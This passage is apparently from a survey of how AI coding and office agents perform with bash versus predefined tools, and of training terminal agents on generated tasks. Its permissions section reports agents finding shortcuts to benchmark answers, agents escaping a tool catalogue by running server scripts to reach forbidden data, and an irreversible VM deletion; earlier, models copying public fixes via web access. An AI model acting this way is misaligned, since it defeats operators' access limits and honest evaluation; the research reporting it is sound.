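The instructions are harder to rule out as a cause. The bash-only agents had instructions to read, search and edit through bash, but a separate list of rules still described bash as a tool for running tests, checking code style and inspecting changes in Git. A strong model may ignore this inconsistency, but a weaker one may take the list literally and look for other tools to read and edit files.

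Web access is another possible confound, because the fixes for SWE-bench tasks are public. Fan and colleagues left out web search for this reason but kept `web_fetch`. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models retrieved the original fix in 312 of 439 attempts in early runs with web access, and they discarded those results. An agent can also download pages through bash, but a dedicated tool may make it more likely to do so. If the models in Fan and colleagues' experiment copied fixes more often with `web_fetch` than with bash alone, copying explains part of the tools' advantage on SWE-bench.

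The comparison also covers only one harness configuration, with planning on and a context window of 128,000 tokens. The tools might have a different effect without planning or with less room for old outputs.

### When the interface changes the ranking

On SWE-bench, Mistral Medium leads the 550B Nemotron by 2.8 points (68.6 to 65.8) when both have the predefined tools. With bash alone, the 550B Nemotron leads by 24.0 points (69.4 to 45.4). A benchmark's ranking of these two models would therefore depend on which interface it used.

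The formula s(m, h) = a(m) + b(h) + c(m, h), introduced for the bash-only leaderboard, shows how much of this comes from c, the fit between model and harness. If M is Mistral Medium and N is the 550B Nemotron, one can subtract one lead from the other:

[s(M, tools) − s(N, tools)] − [s(M, bash) − s(N, bash)] = 2.8 − (−24.0) = 26.8.

The subtraction cancels a and b, so the 26.8 points come entirely from c. Their standard error is about 4 points, so chance can't account for them. Mistral Medium's lead with the tools is only 14 tasks and could be due to chance, but the two models are far apart without the tools.

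The gap between two models can also shrink without their order reversing. Mistral Medium beats the 120B Nemotron by 24.6 points with the predefined tools but by only 3.0 points with bash alone. On Terminal-Bench, the four models rank in the same order with both interfaces.

One remedy is to give each model the interface it does better with. The 550B Nemotron would then score 69.4 percent and Mistral Medium 68.6 percent, a difference of four tasks. This estimates more fairly what each model can do, but it doubles the amount of testing, and picking the higher of two noisy scores slightly inflates both models' results.

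Developers report different scores when they choose their own set-ups. NVIDIA reports 70.7 percent for the 550B model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and Mistral reports 77.6 percent for Mistral Medium. Settings unrelated to tools may explain part of the nine-point gap between Mistral's figure and the best one here. For example, Mistral recommends a temperature of 0.7 when the model reasons at length, while Fan and colleagues set it to zero.

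A single additional tool can also reverse a ranking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compares MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on *SWE-bench Pro*, the harder benchmark that OpenAI recommended. Adding an assistant agent that searches the code changed which model scored higher, with everything else the same.

### How often the interface matters this much

Most newer models seem to depend less on the interface. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 of the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks. It solved 36 and 37 in two runs, compared with 35 or 36 in three runs with the tools. When they removed the shell instead, it solved 34. Forty-five tasks are too few to detect small differences, but there is no sign of a drop like Mistral Medium's. Across four models and a larger set of tasks, the average scores in Claude Code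 and the bash-only mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared mini-SWE-agent, which provides only bash, with two harnesses that have file tools, Pi and OpenCode, on 642 tasks. Scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 varied by less than two points across the three harnesses. Inkling solved 89.9 percent of the tasks with bash alone, 91.6 percent in OpenCode and 84.1 percent in Pi. Because Inkling's best and worst scores both came from harnesses with file tools, the presence of such tools can't be the main reason for the spread.

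Large differences still occur, and they sometimes favour bash. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent with three other harnesses on a benchmark in which agents handle a series of requests on the same code. None of the three raised the score of any of the four models tested. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29.3 points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, and it broke working features more often in all three of the other harnesses.

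A tester who wants to use a single interface can check for such mismatches with a small trial. In 30 SWE-bench attempts, Mistral Medium would leave the code unedited about ten times with bash alone and probably never with the predefined tools.

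## Office tasks through five interfaces

An agent that repairs software can use bash to do everything that file tools can do, so experiments on bug fixing can vary the interface while holding capability roughly constant. This is harder in office work, where an agent moves between applications, writes to colleagues and edits spreadsheets. With predefined tools, it can do only what the tools' designer included.

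In *Is Bash All You Need?* (September 2026), Mak, Suresh and colleagues compared five interfaces on office tasks. Agents scored 24.6 points higher with bash alone than with predefined tools on one benchmark, and 6.2 points higher on the other. Part of this gap is probably due to things the tools couldn't do at all.

### The benchmarks and the interfaces

The first benchmark, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), simulates a small software company with four services: GitLab for code, Plane for project management, ownCloud for files and RocketChat for messages. A language model plays the agent's 17 coworkers. In one task, the agent has to check job applicants' CVs in ownCloud against hiring requirements in RocketChat. Other tasks involve programming. A program gives partial credit for each checkpoint the agent reaches. The best agent in the paper's tests completed 30 percent of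 the tasks.

The second, *APEX-Agents* (2026), has 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agent uses a shared set of files to do work such as reviewing a contract or valuing a company in a spreadsheet. A language model judges whether the agent met each of the task's criteria, and the score is the share of criteria met.

Mak and colleagues ran Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all 480 of these tasks and on 174 from TheAgentCompany. They kept the task text, the basic prompt and the stopping rules the same and changed the interface:

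| Interface | What the agent has |
|---|---|
| Tools only | 60 predefined tools for TheAgentCompany, 20 for APEX-Agents |
| Tools and bash | The same tools and a shell |
| Bash only | A shell |
| Bash and self-written tools | A shell and a folder that persists from task to task, with encouragement to save reusable scripts in it |
| Programmatic tool calling | Python programs that can act only by calling the predefined tools |

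### Scores and costs

Each cell gives the result for Opus 4.8 first, then GPT-5.5:

| Interface | TheAgentCompany: score | Cost per task | APEX-Agents: score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 44.9% / 45.3% | $1.20 / $0.66 | 41.1% / 39.8% | $0.73 / $0.52 |
| Tools and bash | 67.2% / 66.3% | $0.55 / $0.60 | 47.2% / 45.5% | $0.60 / $0.42 |
| Bash only | 69.4% / 67.1% | $0.37 / $0.56 | 48.5% / 44.6% | $0.48 / $0.40 |
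| Bash and self-written tools | 67.1% / 66.4% | $0.35 / $0.61 | 46.9% / 45.9% | $0.50 / $0.44 |
| Programmatic tool calling | 52.9% / 45.1% | $0.64 / $0.54 | 40.1% / 37.8% | $0.61 / $0.48 |

Both models performed better and used fewer tokens with bash alone than with tools only. On TheAgentCompany, Opus used 72 percent fewer tokens (264,000 per task instead of 945,000) and GPT-5.5 used 19 percent fewer. On APEX-Agents, each used 46 percent fewer.

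To compare two interfaces, Mak and colleagues subtracted one score from the other for each task and model, then averaged the differences. This removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals, in percentage points:

| Comparison | TheAgentCompany | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Bash only minus tools only | +24.6 [20.6, 29.0] | +6.2 [3.6, 8.7] |
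| Tools and bash minus bash only | −0.6 [−3.0, 1.9] | −0.2 [−2.4, 1.9] |
| Self-written tools minus bash only | −1.6 [−3.6, 0.3] | −0.2 [−2.4, 2.0] |
| Programmatic tool calling minus tools only | +3.5 [0.8, 6.2] | −1.5 [−3.9, 0.9] |
| Bash only minus programmatic tool calling | +21.2 [17.0, 25.5] | +7.7 [5.2, 10.2] |

The first difference on TheAgentCompany is slightly larger than the gap between the scores, because the scores weight tasks by effort and the paired comparison weights them equally.

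Agents with a shell did not measurably benefit from also having the predefined tools. On TheAgentCompany, the extra tools roughly doubled Opus's token use.

Bash's advantage was more consistent on TheAgentCompany than on APEX-Agents. On TheAgentCompany, bash scored higher than the tools in 161 of the 348 task-model pairs and lower in 15. On APEX-Agents, it scored higher in 220 of 960 pairs and lower in 144. Much of the variation on APEX-Agents is probably chance, since bash with the tools and bash alone also scored differently in 318 of the 960 pairs, even though their averages were almost identical.

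The interface mattered most in software engineering and least in corporate law, where all five interfaces scored about the same. The causes of failure may explain this difference. A language model sorted the failed attempts by cause, and on APEX-Agents the most common causes with every interface were omitted requirements, misapplied rules or definitions, and wrong numbers or formats. An agent that misreads a contract clause will answer wrongly whether it opened the contract with a tool or a command. On TheAgentCompany, by contrast, agents that had only tools failed mainly because they left work unfinished or couldn't get access to something they needed.

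### How agents used the shell

The shell lets an agent join several operations in one action, and both models almost always did this. Composed commands made up 94.3 percent of bash-only calls on TheAgentCompany and 96.5 percent on APEX-Agents. But Mak and colleagues defined composition broadly. They searched the text of each call for signs such as a pipe, a loop or more than one line, so a two-line Python program also counts.

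Other measurements reveal two different habits:

| Bash-only calls | TheAgentCompany | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Median commands per call | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Median lines of code per call | 2 | 12 |
| Calls with a loop or condition | 27.5% | 67.8% |

On TheAgentCompany, the agents chained several small programs on a line or two, often ones that process text or send web requests. On APEX-Agents, they tended to write a longer Python script inside a single command, and most of the loops and conditions were in these scripts. GPT-5.5 did this most, with a median of one command per call. The counts describe what the agents wrote, some of which may not have run. In `a || b`, for example, the shell runs `b` only if `a` fails.

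Even so, a median of four commands is well above one operation at a time. In the bug-fixing experiment by Xu, Saghir and colleagues, even the model that combined the most operations averaged only 1.5 per bash action, though they counted differently and tested older models.

Agents that could combine operations in bash made only slightly fewer calls on TheAgentCompany. The median attempt took 12.8 calls with bash and 14.0 with tools only. But the names, arguments and results of those calls came to 9,000 tokens with bash, compared with 19,600 with tools only. Agents also repeated themselves less with bash, where 0.3 percent of calls were exact copies of an earlier call in the same task, compared with 16.2 percent with tools only. Mak and colleagues suggest that a loop in the shell can hide such repetition inside one call.

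On APEX-Agents, the median number of calls fell from 13.0 to 7.5, but bash's advantage in score was much smaller. The number of calls saved doesn't predict how much an agent's score improves.

### How much of the gap is missing capability?

TheAgentCompany comes without predefined tools for language models, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 themselves. Fifty-four operate the four services and six handle files in the agent's workspace. The researchers say the tools cover what the tasks need but not everything a shell can reach.

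*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) offers a larger set of tools for the same services, built from their application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other programs send them requests. It has 1,085 tools for GitLab and 520 for RocketChat, while Mak and colleagues have 19 and 9. Most of the extra tools are probably irrelevant to the 174 tasks, so the difference in numbers alone proves little.

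None of the 60 tools runs a program, which is a more serious omission. An agent can write a Python file with `tac_workspace_write_file` but can't execute it. Besides the tools, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues gave their agent a shell and Python, which they considered necessary for TheAgentCompany's tasks. Mak and colleagues found the largest gap in software engineering, where running code matters most.

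The 20 tools for APEX-Agents come from the benchmark itself, so its designers presumably chose them with these tasks in mind. But the benchmark also includes a server for running code, which Mak and colleagues used as the shell. Agents with only the tools therefore lacked a means of calculation that the benchmark normally offers, which is a handicap in valuing a company.

Programmatic tool calling partly tests whether bash's advantage comes from composition. It has the same catalogue as the tools-only interface, but the agent can combine calls with loops and conditions. If composition explained most of bash's advantage, programmatic tool calling should have recovered most of the 24.6-point gap on TheAgentCompany. It recovered 3.5 points there and none on APEX-Agents, which suggests that bash's advantage comes more from capabilities the catalogue lacks. The test is imperfect, however, because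 the agents wrote many faulty programs. On TheAgentCompany, only 65.2 percent of their calls succeeded, compared with over 90 percent with the other interfaces.

#### A direct test on business software

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, separated missing capability from the shell's other advantages more directly. The researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells software for managing companies' internal services. They built 729 tasks across ServiceNow's platform, GitLab, and ERPNext, an accounting and stock-control program. One agent had a shell, from which it could send requests to each platform's API. Another had predefined tools from public MCP servers, which the researchers did not write or extend.

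For 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, the catalogue of 83 tools had no suitable tool. An agent might have to order a tablet computer, for example, with no tool for placing orders. Bechard and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the 444 tasks for which suitable tools existed. They also tested an agent with a single tool, `api_call(method, path, body, query)`, which sends any request to the platform's API. This agent has no shell, can't save files and can't join calls. The results are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 first, then Opus 4.6:

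| Interface | All 729 tasks | 444 tasks with suitable tools | Cost per task, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined tools | 32.9% / 39.2% | 51.6% / 60.0% | $0.51 / $0.58 |
| Shell | 72.7% / 78.7% | 72.7% / 78.8% | $0.56 / $1.22 |
| `api_call` only | 73.5% / 79.2% | – | $0.15 / $0.25 |

Removing the tasks without suitable tools cut the shell's lead from about 40 points to about 20. Smaller gaps in capability remained, because the existing tools often couldn't set everything a task required. For example, a tool for reporting an incident might accept only a handful of fields although the API accepts dozens.

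With `api_call`, the agent did as well as with the shell and cost much less. On these tasks, the shell's advantage over the catalogue came almost entirely from what it let the agent reach, and composing commands added little.

ERPNext supports the same conclusion. Its server offers only seven tools, but they can create, read and update any type of record. Sonnet with these tools came within 12 points of Sonnet with a shell. On ServiceNow, which has 83 narrow tools, it fell 62 points short.

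However, an agent can complete most of the tasks with a few requests, so they offered little opportunity for composition. Bechard and colleagues point out that a shell can update dozens of records in one loop, while `api_call` needs a separate call for each. A shell can also save a large table to a file and extract the few relevant lines, whereas every result of `api_call` goes straight to the model.

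The result also applies to catalogues not written for these tasks. Mak and colleagues designed theirs for the benchmark, so missing tools may explain less of their gap. A run with a generic request tool and a way to execute code, but no shell, would show how much they explain. The bug-fixing results also fit the missing-tools explanation, since success rates barely differed when all interfaces had the same capabilities.

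### Tools that agents wrote for themselves

A shell agent can fill gaps in its tools by writing scripts. In the interface with self-written tools, Mak and colleagues encouraged agents to save these scripts and reuse them in later tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Tools written | Used again in a later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany | Opus 4.8 | 21 | 12 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 12 | 6 |
| APEX-Agents | Opus 4.8 | 32 | 14 |
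| | GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 |

Agents used some of these tools often. On TheAgentCompany, they used a script for exchanging files with ownCloud in 122 of the 348 task-model pairs. On APEX-Agents, they used `extract_text.py`, which extracts text from documents, in 254 of 960 pairs. Most of the popular scripts that agents wrote on TheAgentCompany duplicated the catalogue's predefined tools for RocketChat, ownCloud and Plane.

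The saved scripts made commands shorter but didn't raise scores. On tasks where agents used them, the average score was 0.6 points lower than with bash alone on TheAgentCompany and 0.1 points higher on APEX-Agents. Those APEX-Agents tasks also used 63,000 more tokens on average. The scripts were no more reliable than new code. They succeeded about as often as new code with Opus and somewhat less often with GPT-5.5, partly because GPT-5.5 passed them invalid arguments.

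Bechard and colleagues got better results when they let a shell agent keep notes and scripts in a folder. With Sonnet 4.6, the average cost per task fell by 43.7 percent on ServiceNow and 23.9 percent on ERPNext, and the success rate rose by 3.4 and 5.3 points. On GitLab, the success rate rose by only 1.6 points and the cost went up slightly.

The contents of the folder may explain the difference. Most of the saved text recorded facts about the platform that the agent had learned through mistakes, such as which API field corresponds to a label on the screen, or that one ERPNext setting does the opposite of what its name suggests. Such notes save a later agent from repeating the same search. On GitLab, whose API the model already knew well, the agent saved only two files. Mak and colleagues, by contrast, mainly asked for reusable commands, and a capable model can easily rewrite a short command.

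The tasks ran in sequence in both experiments, so the benefit depends partly on which tasks came first. Bechard and colleagues also used one model and one pass and don't treat their figures as precise estimates.

### Programs over a fixed catalogue

In programmatic tool calling, a model writes its actions as code, an idea that goes back to CodeAct. Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced CodeAct in 2024 in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. Most agents then wrote tool calls as plain text or in JSON, a standard format for structured data. CodeAct has the model write Python instead, so it can store a result in a variable, pass it to another tool or repeat a call in a loop.

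Wang and colleagues tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically need several calls to several tools. Twelve models had their highest success rate with code. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 percent of tasks with code, 53.7 percent with text and 52.4 percent with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns per task with code than with either other format. The weaker open models gained little from code, and none solved more than 16 percent in any format.

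In another test, the model had to make only one call, so loops and variables could not help. For most models, code did about as well as the other formats or better, which suggests that models also benefit from having seen so much code in training.

CodeAct is less restrictive than programmatic tool calling because its programs can import any installed Python package. Later products restrict programs to the developer's tools. In OpenAI's version, for example, the model writes JavaScript and the developer decides which tools the program may call.

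#### Writing the calls correctly

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared JSON calls with programs on 309 items from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with programs as with JSON, but the average over all 14 was 77.0 percent with programs and 78.6 percent with JSON.

Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, caused the drop. They lost between 20 and 27 points each because they wrote the characters `\n` where a program needs a line break, which caused syntax errors. Without these three models, the average was 82.3 percent with programs and 78.0 percent with JSON. Newer models gained the most, with GPT-5.6 Sol rising from 72.2 to 82.8 percent.

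Programs had a clear advantage when a task needed very many calls at once. Claude Sonnet 5 could write up to 70 JSON calls in one response without omitting any. Its accuracy fell to 75 percent at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With a program, it made all 100 calls. But GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 calls in JSON, so not every model has this limit. Below about 26 calls, programs used more tokens than JSON because their instructions are longer.

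The test leaves out much of the difficulty of real work because its functions return only the arguments they receive. In one item, the model has to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. The circumference function doesn't calculate anything, so the model's program has to compute the value before calling the next function. Patel and colleagues measured whether models write calls correctly. A program on TheAgentCompany also has to handle what the calls return, including errors and missing data, which may be why so many programs failed there.

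Those agents also combined few calls, with a median of two per program. Programmatic tool calling was still cheaper than ordinary tool calls for both models on both benchmarks, because intermediate results stayed out of the prompt. On TheAgentCompany, it raised Opus's score by 8 points and left GPT-5.5's unchanged.

#### Costs that depend on the task and the agent

When Yang, Yu and Desell gave Claude Code and Codex a single tool for running code, success rates hardly changed, but costs rose or fell depending on the task and the agent. The tool runs Python and bash in a persistent session, so it is closer to a shell than to a fixed set of tools. The experiment therefore tests the effect of writing actions as code, not of limiting which actions are possible.

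On SWE-bench, Codex saved money with the code tool by doing more with each response. It made 17.1 tool calls per attempt instead of 22.9, with about the same number of model responses. It also avoided extremely long outputs by writing scripts that printed only what it needed. The 99th-percentile output length was under 17,000 characters with the code tool, compared with about 40,000, the limit, with its usual tools.

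Removing only the editing tools and keeping bash made Codex 4.8 percent more expensive than with all its tools, so the saving did not come from having fewer tools to choose from. Yang, Yu and Desell could restrict Codex only through instructions, but it used a forbidden editing tool in less than 1 percent of calls.

Claude Code's extra cost on SWE-bench came largely from tasks it failed. The increase was 14.4 percent across all tasks but 4.1 percent on the 49 that it usually solved with every interface, and neither increase was statistically significant. The agent still wrote 44 percent more output on those 49 tasks because it had to express each edit as a script. An operator's savings therefore depend on the agent, how much editing the work involves and how often the agent fails.

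### A case where SQL beat the shell

A shell isn't the best interface for every kind of data. *Testing if "bash is all you need"* (Goyal, 2026) describes a test by Braintrust, which sells evaluation software. Agents answered questions about GitHub issues and pull requests, such as how many open issues mention security. One agent could query a database in SQL. Another used bash on the same data stored as JSON files, and a third had only tools for searching and reading those files.

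| Interface | Correct answers | Tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL | 100% | 156,000 | $0.51 | 45 s |
| Bash | 52.7% | 1,062,000 | $3.34 | 401 s |
| Search and read tools | 63.0% | 1,276,000 | $3.89 | 126 s |

The bash agent chained programs such as `find`, `grep` and `awk` into elaborate commands, but it answered fewer questions correctly than the agent with simple file tools. Combining commands helps only if they suit the data. For example, a database can use shared fields to match a bug report to a later pull request submitted as a fix. In the shell, the agent has to discover how the files are organised and write the matching code itself.

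The first results exaggerated the difference. The test used just-bash as its shell, which was so slow with 68,000 files that commands timed out. Braintrust and the company Vercel also corrected five questions whose expected answers were wrong or ambiguous. After these fixes, the gap narrowed significantly, though Goyal gives no new figure for bash.

An agent with both bash and the database was the most reliable. It answered questions in SQL, then searched the files to check the results, and used about twice as many tokens as an agent with SQL alone. The agent with only SQL sometimes made mistakes on repeated runs.

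The test partly compares data formats, because only the SQL agents had a database. An agent with an ordinary shell can also query a database, or load JSON files into one. But the test is a good argument for giving an agent a query tool when the data are already in tables.

### Permissions and audits

Mak and colleagues recommend bash where a company can isolate the agent's commands, and programmatic tool calling where security or compliance rules require a list of approved actions. Tools on that list can also enforce rules, such as a maximum refund, that an account's general permissions may be too coarse to express.

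A catalogue also makes the agent's log easier to check. Each entry names an operation and its arguments, so an auditor can search for every refund. With a shell, the same refund may be one line of a script that the agent wrote to a file, ran and deleted. Agents with a shell may also find ways to skip the work. During development, some found shortcuts to TheAgentCompany's answers, and Mak and colleagues blocked these shortcuts before the final runs.

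Bechard and colleagues accept that predefined tools are better for permissions and audits, but argue that companies can get most of the benefit by controlling the agent's account. In a sample of their shell agent's work, 97.3 percent of calls used `curl`, a program that sends requests over the web. Approving `curl` and forbidding other commands would restrict little, because `curl` can reach the entire API. A read-only account prevents changes no matter what commands the agent writes. A separate program can keep a log, and can hold the password and add it to each request so that the agent never sees it. They haven't tested these safeguards against an agent that tries to get around them, and their own set-up left the login details where the agent could read them.

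They also found that a catalogue can restrict less than it appears to. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, agents with predefined tools reached data that no tool was meant to provide. The agents used one of these tools to create a script on the server and then ran it. A catalogue limits an agent only if none of its tools can execute code. A catalogue also doesn't prevent mistakes with approved tools. In the tests by Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, GPT-5 accidentally and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine.

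How much quality a company loses by restricting its agents' tools depends on the work. In corporate law, the five interfaces scored about the same, so a company could require approved tools with little loss of quality. On the programming and administrative tasks of TheAgentCompany, the same restriction lowered scores by about 21 points even with programmatic tool calling, though adding the missing tools might recover some of that loss.

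## Training agents in generated terminal environments

The comparisons of interfaces so far used models as released. Training can also make a model better at using a shell, but it takes thousands of tasks, each with a container and a verifier. Benchmarks written by people rarely have more than a few hundred tasks. In 2026, several groups used language models to generate such tasks and then trained open-weight models on them. Most measured the result on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 tasks, so each task is worth about 1.1 percentage points.

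### Imitation and reinforcement learning

In imitation learning, a stronger model (the teacher) attempts many tasks, and a student model learns to reproduce its trajectories. Let h_t be everything the agent has seen and done up to step t, a_t the teacher's action at that step, and π_θ(a | h) the probability that a student with parameters θ gives to action a after history h. For N trajectories, Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, write the loss as

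L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | h_t),

where i runs over the trajectories and t over the steps of each. Training lowers L, which makes the teacher's actions more likely. If the teacher solved the log task with a pipeline, the student learns to write that pipeline after that request, even if it would never have come up with it alone.

The student learns only from situations that the teacher reached, and the teacher's ability limits what the student can learn. Training on more of each teacher trajectory doesn't always help. Dang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on only the beginning of each trajectory and varied the cut-off from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench 1.0, the number of tasks that the student solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 24 to 29 with a cut-off of 12,000 tokens, then fell to 26 with 16,000. Students trained on short beginnings tended to stop too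 early, while those trained on the longest ones kept working longer than necessary.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself. A verifier scores each attempt, typically with a reward of 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise, and training makes the actions in better attempts more likely. To decide what counts as better, a widely used method called GRPO runs a group of G attempts at the same task. If their rewards are R_1, …, R_G, the group-relative advantage of attempt i is

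A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G),

where std is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage, including mistakes that the agent later repaired.

The update uses the ratio ρ = π_θ(a | h) / π_old(a | h), which measures how much more likely an action has become since the model made the attempts. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SETA*, maximise the average of

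min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂)A),

minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits, so a single batch of attempts can't change the model too much.

If all attempts in a group succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, so tasks are useful only if it solves them in some attempts and fails in others.

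### Endless Terminals

Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, built a generator that needs no human-written tasks. It works in four stages:

1. A language model writes a task description for a randomly chosen category, level of complexity and scenario, such as an engineer debugging from logs. It also writes facts that the agent will never see, such as the exact contents of files and the expected results.
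2. The model writes a definition of the container and tests of its starting state. If the tests fail, the model sees the errors and tries again, for up to three rounds.
3. The model writes tests for the finished task, based on the hidden facts. The generator checks that these tests fail in the untouched container.
4. OpenAI's o3 attempts the task 16 times, and the generator keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.

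The log task could come from such a generator. The hidden facts would include the five correct file names, and the starting tests would check that the 40 logs exist.

The last stage discards about half of the candidates, including impossible tasks and solvable ones that are too hard for o3. This leaves 3,255 tasks, many of them about file operations and logs. The remaining tasks are often easy for a strong model, and o3 solved about half of them in all 16 attempts.

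In each turn during training, the agent writes its reasoning and one shell command, and the harness returns the output and whether the command succeeded. The shell stays open between turns, unlike in mini-SWE-agent. An attempt ends when the agent declares the task done or has used 16 turns or 16,000 tokens. The agent then receives a reward of 1 or 0 based on the tests, with no partial credit.

Gandhi and colleagues train with PPO, an older method than GRPO that clips its updates in the same way. PPO usually compares a reward with the prediction of a second learned model, rather than with a group average as GRPO does.

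They trained three models and tested them on new tasks from the generator, on a development set from the OpenThinker project and on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

| Model | New generated tasks | OpenThinker set | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 1.0% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 3.9% → 8.5% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, after imitation | 42.6% → 59.0% | 9.7% → 10.2% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

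Little of the improvement carried over to tasks from other sources. Qwen2.5-7B solved five times as many generated tasks as before, but its gain on Terminal-Bench was equivalent to one task in 89, which could be due to chance. Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained to imitate 15,000 teacher trajectories, gained the equivalent of five tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The same model gained only half a point on the OpenThinker set, which includes repairs to software projects that hardly resemble the generated tasks.

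The Qwen3-8B model's failures suggest gaps in its training. It failed all five attempts at 77 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. It got stuck repeating the same commands on 30 of these and ran out of turns on 20, with 11 tasks in both groups. After a first error, 49 percent of its commands were distinct in successful attempts, compared with 18 percent in those that ended in a loop. The model could take 64 turns in the test but only 16 in training, so it had never practised long tasks.

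### Three other training efforts

Shen and colleagues base their tasks on problems that people have already solved, drawn from sources that include Stack Overflow and Ask Ubuntu questions with accepted answers, data science notebooks, and pairs of requests and shell commands. One language-model agent turns each problem into a draft task, and another writes the container, instructions, tests and a reference solution. The tests must all fail before any work is done and all pass after the reference solution runs. The collection has 4,567 tasks, but the group trained Qwen3-8B on only 560 of them to save computation.

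*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (February 2026) uses only imitation. The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced about 490,000 trajectories. Somewhat under half are on existing problems in mathematics, programming and software repair, and the rest are on generated terminal tasks. Many of the generated tasks combine three to five basic skills, such as parsing a file and searching a graph.

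*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) returned to reinforcement learning with 13,565 tasks. Its generator draws nine properties for each task, including the field of work, the number of commands it should take and the type of test. Some tasks involve images, audio or compiled programs, which the agent has to examine with command-line tools. *TMAX* trained Qwen3.5-9B with a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

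| Work | Training | Starting model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 3,255 tasks | Qwen3-8B, after imitation | 1.1% → 6.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 560 tasks | Qwen3-8B | 3.1% → 10.7% |
| *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* | Imitation, about 490,000 trajectories | Qwen3-8B | 2.5% → 13.0% |
| | | Qwen3-32B | 3.4% → 27.4% |
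| Ivison and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 13,565 tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | 21.0% → 33.0% |

The 10.7 percent for SETA is an average over eight runs. The 12 percent in the paper's abstract comes from the best of them.

### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from the starting model. Before any of this training, Qwen3.5-9B scored higher than all three trained versions of Qwen3-8B. When Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on their data, it reached only 6.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, close to the Endless Terminals result on version 2.0.

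They also trained Qwen3.5-9B on other groups' tasks with their own recipe, which separates the effect of the tasks from that of the model. Terminal-Bench Lite is a set of 100 tasks on which small models score higher:

| Training tasks for Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 20.5% |
| TerminalTraj | 52.5% | 15.9% |
| SETA | 59.2% | 26.5% |
| SWE-Smith (software repair) | 60.2% | 27.3% |
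| Tasks generated by Qwen3.5-9B itself | 62.0% | 27.3% |
| Endless Terminals | 62.0% | 28.4% |
| TMAX | 65.6% | 29.6% |

The standard errors are between one and two points, so chance could explain the differences among the last five rows on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Endless Terminals, which produced the lowest score in the earlier comparison, does about as well as TMAX when each is used to train the same model. The choice of tasks can still matter, since training on TerminalTraj lowered the score on version 2.1. Training on software-repair tasks helped as much as training on most of the terminal tasks. Training on TMAX also improved software repair, raising the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 46.2 to 55.3 percent.

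#### Imitation when the teacher is much stronger

Among the Qwen3-8B models, the one trained by imitation did best. A model that solves 3 percent of Terminal-Bench tasks will fail every attempt at many difficult tasks, and a pass-or-fail reward then provides no training signal. The model can still learn from a teacher's trajectories on those tasks. The teacher here, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores 38.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the student had a lot to learn from it.

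A teacher model's failed attempts may be useful training data. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Qwen3-8B scored 12.4 percent after training on all 264,207 of the teacher's trajectories on generated tasks, and 5.1 percent after training on only the 83,448 successful ones. The researchers suggest that failed attempts contain realistic errors and recoveries. But the full set is also about three times as large, and the experiment doesn't show which difference explains the higher score.

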